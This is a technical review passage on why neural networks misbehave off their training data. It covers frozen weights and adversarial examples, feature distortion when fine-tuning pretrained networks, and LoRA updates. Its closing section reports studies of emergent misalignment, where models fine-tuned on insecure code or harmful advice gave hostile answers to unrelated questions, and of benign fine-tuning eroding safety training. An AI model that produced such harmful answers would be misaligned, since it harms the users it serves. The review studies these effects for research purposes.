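Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% is enough to violate the theorems' assumption. Along the other directions, the weights still change, but slowly.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues later argued, in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), that this slowness causes adversarial examples in a different way. They proved that for linear classifiers with one or two layers, directions with less variance take proportionally longer to learn, as in Advani and Saxe's analysis.

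They illustrate this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but a hummingbird can have shorter wings than a large insect, so the network also needs to learn whether the animal has a beak, a feature with much less variance. Until it does, its decision boundary lies too close to many animals. They attribute the weakness to a useful weight that hasn't grown yet, whereas Melamed and colleagues' attack exploits random weights that training left unchanged.

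To test the idea, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, although the training loss was near zero after about ten. Resistance to attack kept improving long after test accuracy had levelled off, and it improved faster with a method that takes larger steps in directions of low curvature. With that method, about 80% of test digits withstood attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They cite a figure of 3.5% from earlier work for an ordinarily trained network. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, didn't improve with longer training.

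After 4,000 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard attack failed on about 60% of images, compared with the 47% that the paper quotes for a network trained on adversarial images. The 60% may overstate the network's robustness, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss, which nearly vanishes when a network is extremely confident. A different attack might still change how the network classifies some of those images.

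*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) gives further evidence that leaving the usual range of images is especially harmful. As random changes to the images grew, accuracy fell sooner when the changes left what the paper calls the image subspace than when they stayed within it. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy usually fell more gradually in matched networks without batch normalisation, so the initial weights can't be the whole explanation.

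### Curved data

The theorems also require the data subspace to be flat. The points on a circle form a one-dimensional curve but span the whole plane, so no first-layer weight is frozen in the direction of a step inwards or outwards off the circle. The sphere experiment doesn't test this case, because its orthogonal attacks moved points out of the entire flat subspace that contains the sphere. Melamed and colleagues pose the open problem of when small changes orthogonal to a curved dataset can flip the label.

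*How to track your tangent space* uses a theorem by Anders and colleagues to explain that a network's values on a curved surface don't determine its slope away from the surface. But the 2026 paper also found that this slope is highly informative in trained networks, which leftover random weights alone would not explain.

Decision boundaries in real networks also have a more complicated shape than the theorem's single direction $v$ suggests. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest change that altered the predicted class, then repeated the search for 50 directions in total, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next.

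The boundaries must curve around the image to produce this result. With ten classes, an image has at most nine boundaries between its own class and another, so if these were flat, the search would find at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the 50 directions were orthogonal to the training data, so their result isn't evidence for or against the frozen-weight account.

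### Sensitivity within the data subspace

Frozen weights can't explain attacks within the data subspace, but several other mechanisms might. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows that in some two-layer ReLU networks, gradient descent makes each hidden unit learn a weighted average of several useful features. The network classifies clean data correctly but is more vulnerable to attacks than one that keeps the features separate.

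Frozen weights also fail to explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. The direction $v$ is random, so two networks with different initial weights have unrelated versions of it. (A student that starts from its teacher's initial weights would share it, if neither network's training data reached those directions.)

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does cover transfer. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and changing one feature slightly changes others. An attack can combine many of these small side effects. In small artificial networks, the transfer rate between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced them to arrange their features alike. In image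 classifiers, the pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across random seeds, so it must come mostly from the data rather than the initial weights.

On this account, weight decay strong enough to remove leftover initial weights may create a different weakness within the data subspace. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the effective number of dimensions the network used for its features fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the attacks' effects on the classes and the overlaps between those classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that attacks relied more on overlapping features, but it doesn't show that they needed smaller changes to succeed.

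## Fine-tuning a pretrained network

So far, the weights that training left unchanged were mostly random numbers. In a pretrained network, they contain knowledge from earlier training on a large and varied dataset. If the network then trains on a narrower task, any component of its weights that doesn't change retains that earlier knowledge. But the network now uses that component together with weights that did change, which can cause errors on inputs unlike the new training data.

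Practitioners usually give a pretrained network a new last layer, called the head, for the new task. The head starts with random or zero weights and computes the output from the activations below it, called the features. Linear probing trains only the head, while fine-tuning trains all the layers. Fine-tuning usually does better on test data similar to the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it can do worse than linear probing on other data, and they proved why this happens in a simple case (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022).

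### One head for two kinds of features

Kumar and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$, with a new head $v$ and pretrained features $Bx$. Fine-tuning changes the features of the training inputs, but for an input $u$ orthogonal to all of them, the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values. The output for $u$ still changes because the head does. They call this uneven change in the features feature distortion. Training fits the head to the changed features, but the network applies the same head to the unchanged ones.

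Suppose, for example, that a network with one feature computes $f(x) = v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ and the true output is $2(x_1 + x_2)$. Pretraining has produced ideal features, $b = (1, 1)$, and the new head starts at $v = 0.5$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with target 2. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) on the squared error,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 2)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 2)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0.$$

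Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of $-0.75$. Training ends when $vb_1 = 2$. Combining the two conditions gives $b_1^4 - 0.75\,b_1^2 - 4 = 0$, so $b_1 \approx 1.55$ and $v \approx 1.29$.

On $(0, 1)$, the fine-tuned network outputs $vb_2 = 1.29$ instead of 2. Linear probing keeps $b = (1, 1)$ and raises $v$ to 2, which gives the correct output on every input. Fine-tuning did improve the output on $(0, 1)$ from its initial value of 0.5. But part of the increase on the training input came from $b_1$, so the head $v$ stopped growing before it reached 2, the value required because $b_2$ was still 1.

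### What Theorem 3.3 proves

Fine-tuning never passes through a point that is correct on both inputs, so stopping at a different time wouldn't help. The head has to reach 2 for the network to be correct on $(0, 1)$. By then $b_1$ would be $\sqrt{4.75} \approx 2.18$, and the output on the training input would be 4.36.

Theorem 3.3 extends this argument to $k$ features and inputs with $d$ coordinates. It assumes a two-layer linear network, squared error and gradient flow. The training inputs span fewer than $d - k$ dimensions, and the new inputs vary in every direction, so their second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible. The true output is $v_* \cdot B_*x$, and both $B_*$ and the pretrained matrix $B_0$ have orthonormal rows. Their distance, after the best possible rotation, is at most $\epsilon$. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared error $L$ on the new inputs then satisfies, at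 every time during fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt k}\,\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2} - \epsilon\right), \qquad \varphi^2 = \big|(v_0 \cdot v_*)^2 - (v_* \cdot v_*)^2\big|.$$

The vector $w_* = B_*^\top v_*$ contains the true end-to-end weights, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, and $\varphi$ measures how far the head starts from the correct one. The number $c$, which has to be positive, is the cosine of the largest angle between the row space of $B_0$ and the directions orthogonal to the training data. (The printed inequality has no constant factor but needs one. With one perfect feature and a head that starts slightly too small, its right-hand side can be almost twice the actual error at the start of training.)

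The bound is useful only when the pretrained features are good, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side negative. It guarantees an error in only some directions outside the data span. A separate theorem compares linear probing with fine-tuning. If there are enough training examples and they vary in more than $k$ dimensions, the ratio of linear probing's error to fine-tuning's error on the new inputs goes to zero as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones.

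With poor features, fine-tuning can be more accurate than linear probing outside the training data. If the example starts with $b = (1, 2)$, linear probing again ends at $v = 2$ and outputs 4 on $(0, 1)$. Fine-tuning ends at $v = 1.29$ as before and outputs 2.58, which is closer to the true value of 2. Poor features also hurt linear probing on its own training data. If $(1, 1)$ joins the training set with target 4, linear probing cannot fit both examples, because $v$ would have to be 2 for one and $4/3$ for the other. Fine-tuning can fit both by changing the features. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning has the lower error on familiar data whenever the features are imperfect.

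### Tests on ten distribution shifts

They then compared the methods on real image networks. In one test, a network learned to recognise objects in sketches, and the test images were photographs, paintings and clip art of the same kinds of objects. In another, it learned to classify land use from satellite images of North America, and the test images came from Africa and Europe. The table shows average accuracy over six training datasets and ten shifted test datasets.

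| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets, but three of them account for most of the average gap. It won by 24 points on the sketch task and by 18 points on each of two difficult variants of ImageNet. On the other seven datasets, its average advantage was just over one point. All three large gaps occurred with CLIP, a family of networks pretrained on images and captions from the web.

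As the theorem suggests, choosing a better stopping time didn't close the gap between fine-tuning and linear probing. When Kumar and colleagues chose the settings and stopping time that gave the best results on the shifted data, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

The measured feature changes fit the theory less closely. On a dataset of 17 kinds of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167. The familiar features moved further, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones still moved 89% as far, whereas the features of an orthogonal input wouldn't move at all. A polar bear has a lot in common with a black bear, so training on one is bound to affect the features of the other. On the satellite images, the unfamiliar features even moved further than the familiar ones.

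Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing where the theory's conditions did not hold. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to closely resemble CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reached 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. Fine-tuning was also slightly more accurate on ImageNetV2, which is similarly close to ImageNet. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network for the animal task, fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted data and linear probing 66%. On the satellite images, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 40.2% to 37.1%, when they used the shifted data to choose the stopping time. The features for that task were probably poor, since no method exceeded 57% even on images like those in the training data.

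### Probing first

The analysis suggests a simple remedy, which some practitioners already used for other reasons. Linear probing first finds a good head, and fine-tuning then starts from it. Because the head already fits the data, the gradients are small and the features hardly need to change.

The example with one feature shows how much the head's initialization matters. A larger step size for the head also helps, because more of the fitting then happens in the head. If the head learns ten times as fast, gradient flow conserves $v^2/10 - b_1^2$ instead.

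| Training | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Output on $(0,1)$, true value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from $v = 0.5$ | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| The same, head learns ten times as fast | 1.76 | 1.13 | 1.76 |
| Fine-tuning from $v = 1.9$ | 1.92 | 1.04 | 1.92 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the animal experiment, linear probing before fine-tuning reduced the change in the features to less than a tenth of what plain fine-tuning caused. Kumar and colleagues also tried a higher learning rate for the head, and a penalty that held the features' weights near their pretrained values. Both closed part of the gap on shifted data, but probing first did better. With two CLIP networks on the same animal task, however, linear probing alone scored about 1.5 points higher on the shifted images than probing followed by fine-tuning.

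*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives a second reason why probing first helps. The study applied the tangent kernel to RoBERTa, a language model, on 13 text classification datasets. With cross-entropy, the head's weights keep growing during linear probing, as they do for the linear student on hard labels. On one dataset, their norm rose from about 1 to 25, while it stayed near 1 under plain fine-tuning. If the head's weights are ten times as large, a tenth of the feature change moves a score by the same amount, so the features stay closer to their pretrained values.

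The larger head also makes the model's stated confidence less reliable. On another dataset, the largest gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 64 percentage points after probing and fine-tuning, compared with 53 after fine-tuning alone. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant reduced the 64-point gap to 14 points.

Kumar and colleagues described the problem in 2022, and *TRACER* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models such as CLIP still often makes them less robust. It lists probing before fine-tuning as one of several remedies. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that methods that preserve the pretrained weights, features or output scores don't improve robustness for every architecture.

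### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA, which many of the subliminal-learning experiments used, adds a trainable product $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to each weight matrix $W_0$. ($B$ here is the thin matrix that starts at zero, not the feature matrix.) Outside the span of a layer's inputs, this update can disturb the network more than full fine-tuning does, even though it is more restricted.

Let $G$ be the gradient for the full weight matrix. The gradient for $A$ is a multiple of $B^\top G$. If $u$ is orthogonal to all the inputs that the layer receives in training, then $Gu = 0$ and $Au$ keeps its random initial value $A_0u$. With full fine-tuning by gradient descent, the layer's response to $u$ wouldn't change. With LoRA it becomes

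$$Wu = W_0u + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A_0 u,$$

and $B$ is no longer zero after training. The frozen random values in $A_0$ therefore affect the response to $u$ as soon as $B$ starts to grow.

Suppose a linear model has to raise its output on $(1, 0)$ by 1. With rank 1 and $\alpha = 1$, its update is $b\,(a_1, a_2)$, starting from $b = 0$ and $a = (0.5, -0.3)$. Gradient flow ends at $b \approx 0.94$ and $a_1 \approx 1.06$, while $a_2$ stays at $-0.3$. The output on $(0, 1)$ falls by 0.28, although that input is orthogonal to the training data. This change depends on the random initial value of $a_2$. In the hidden layers of a language model, few directions are exactly orthogonal to all the inputs, but something similar should happen along directions in which the inputs vary very little.

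This effect cancels at the start of training when averaged over random choices of $A$. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in a two-layer linear model with a nearly constant kernel, LoRA then changes the features as full fine-tuning does, up to a scale factor. Their guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - 4e^{-(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3)r/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the allowed error. This expression is negative for ranks below 38 at every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the commonly used ranks of 8 and 16.

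Experiments have given mixed results on whether LoRA preserves more of what a model knew than full fine-tuning does. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a language model's token probabilities less. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues theoretically that a low-rank update can do little damage to an old ability spread over many dimensions if the new task needs only a few. The same paper found no such advantage for LoRA when the old ability was ordinary instruction-following instead of reasoning.

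After LoRA training, the strongest singular vectors of a weight matrix sometimes include new ones that are nearly orthogonal to all the pretrained ones. Earlier work found that these "intruder dimensions" cause forgetting and that full fine-tuning doesn't produce them. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) reports that they appear only when the update to a layer exceeds a certain strength, which one can calculate from the pretrained weights. Limiting the update layer by layer reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task.

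Low rank alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets, because the dataset and the starting point of the update also matter. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full fine-tuning on one dataset (6.6 against 5.3 on the paper's scale) and much less on another (0.4 against 2.7). On the first dataset, starting the low-rank matrices in the strongest principal components of the pretrained weights gave a forgetting score of 4.6. Starting them in much weaker components gave about 2.1, with slightly higher accuracy on the new task.

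### Narrow training and distant behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it responds to inputs unlike its training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

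According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in several model families and even with LoRA updates of rank 1. It also isn't specific to code or to harm. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on outdated bird names began to behave more broadly as if they lived in the 19th century. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the changes that narrow fine-tuning makes to a model's representations as often small, sparse and localised.

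These results show that training on one topic can change a model's responses on an unrelated one, which is consistent with the gradient analysis. A layer's gradient has the form $\delta h^\top$, so the inner product of the gradients for two prompts is $(\delta \cdot \delta')(h \cdot h')$. Two prompts on different topics can have similar activations $h$ inside the model, and training on one then also changes the response to the other.

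Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a prediction of this kind, although they measured activations rather than gradients. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and asked each one 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each question's activations lay from the average activations of the training prompts. Questions further from that average tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, with an average rank correlation of $-0.73$, compared with $-0.07$ for the original models.

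The correlation of $-0.73$ probably overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the nearby questions were also more open-ended, which by itself leaves more room for harmful answers.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after LoRA training on narrow harmful data. They measured how much of an unrelated prompt's original activation lay in the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. In a middle layer of the Qwen models they tested, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the shift in the prompt's activation during training matched the shifts for the training prompts. Overlap with random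 directions explained 3%. The relation was much weaker close to the output, in the last layer, where the figures were 26% and 4%.

The similarity between inputs determines how far a change spreads, but what the change is depends on the answers in the training data. The broad misalignment didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code instead of insecure code, or when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. They suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as the code.

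The format of the examples also affects how far the training generalizes. The model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for the reply as a Python string. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment on ordinary questions averaged 52.5% lower with the code format. The overlap therefore depends on surface features as well as meaning.

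Fine-tuning updates that start out orthogonal to the parameter directions affecting some behaviour may not stay orthogonal. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why harmless fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safety training. They consider the few parameter directions to which the model's safe answers are most sensitive, and assume that the first gradients of the new task have almost no component along them. This would be enough to protect the safe answers in a linear model, but in a deep network the gradients change as the parameters move, and can gain a component along those directions.

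A two-parameter example shows the effect. Let $a$ be a parameter that the new task uses and $s$ one on which safety depends, and let the task's loss be $-a - \gamma as$. Products of parameters like $as$ arise in any network with more than one layer. If both start at zero, the first gradient is zero along $s$. But gradient flow gives $ds/dt = \gamma a$, and $a$ grows roughly like the training time $t$, so

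$$s \approx \tfrac12\gamma t^2.$$

If the harm to safety is $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, it grows like $\lambda\gamma^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth for early training under more general conditions.

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as inevitable, but one of their conditions is that the curvature of the new task's loss pulls the parameters towards the sensitive directions. The theorem doesn't show how often real tasks meet this condition. It also assumes that the original model satisfies its safety objectives perfectly, although they say a weaker assumption would be enough.

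The size of these effects in language models is still hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples were enough to undo emergent misalignment, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the two datasets. With matched lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.
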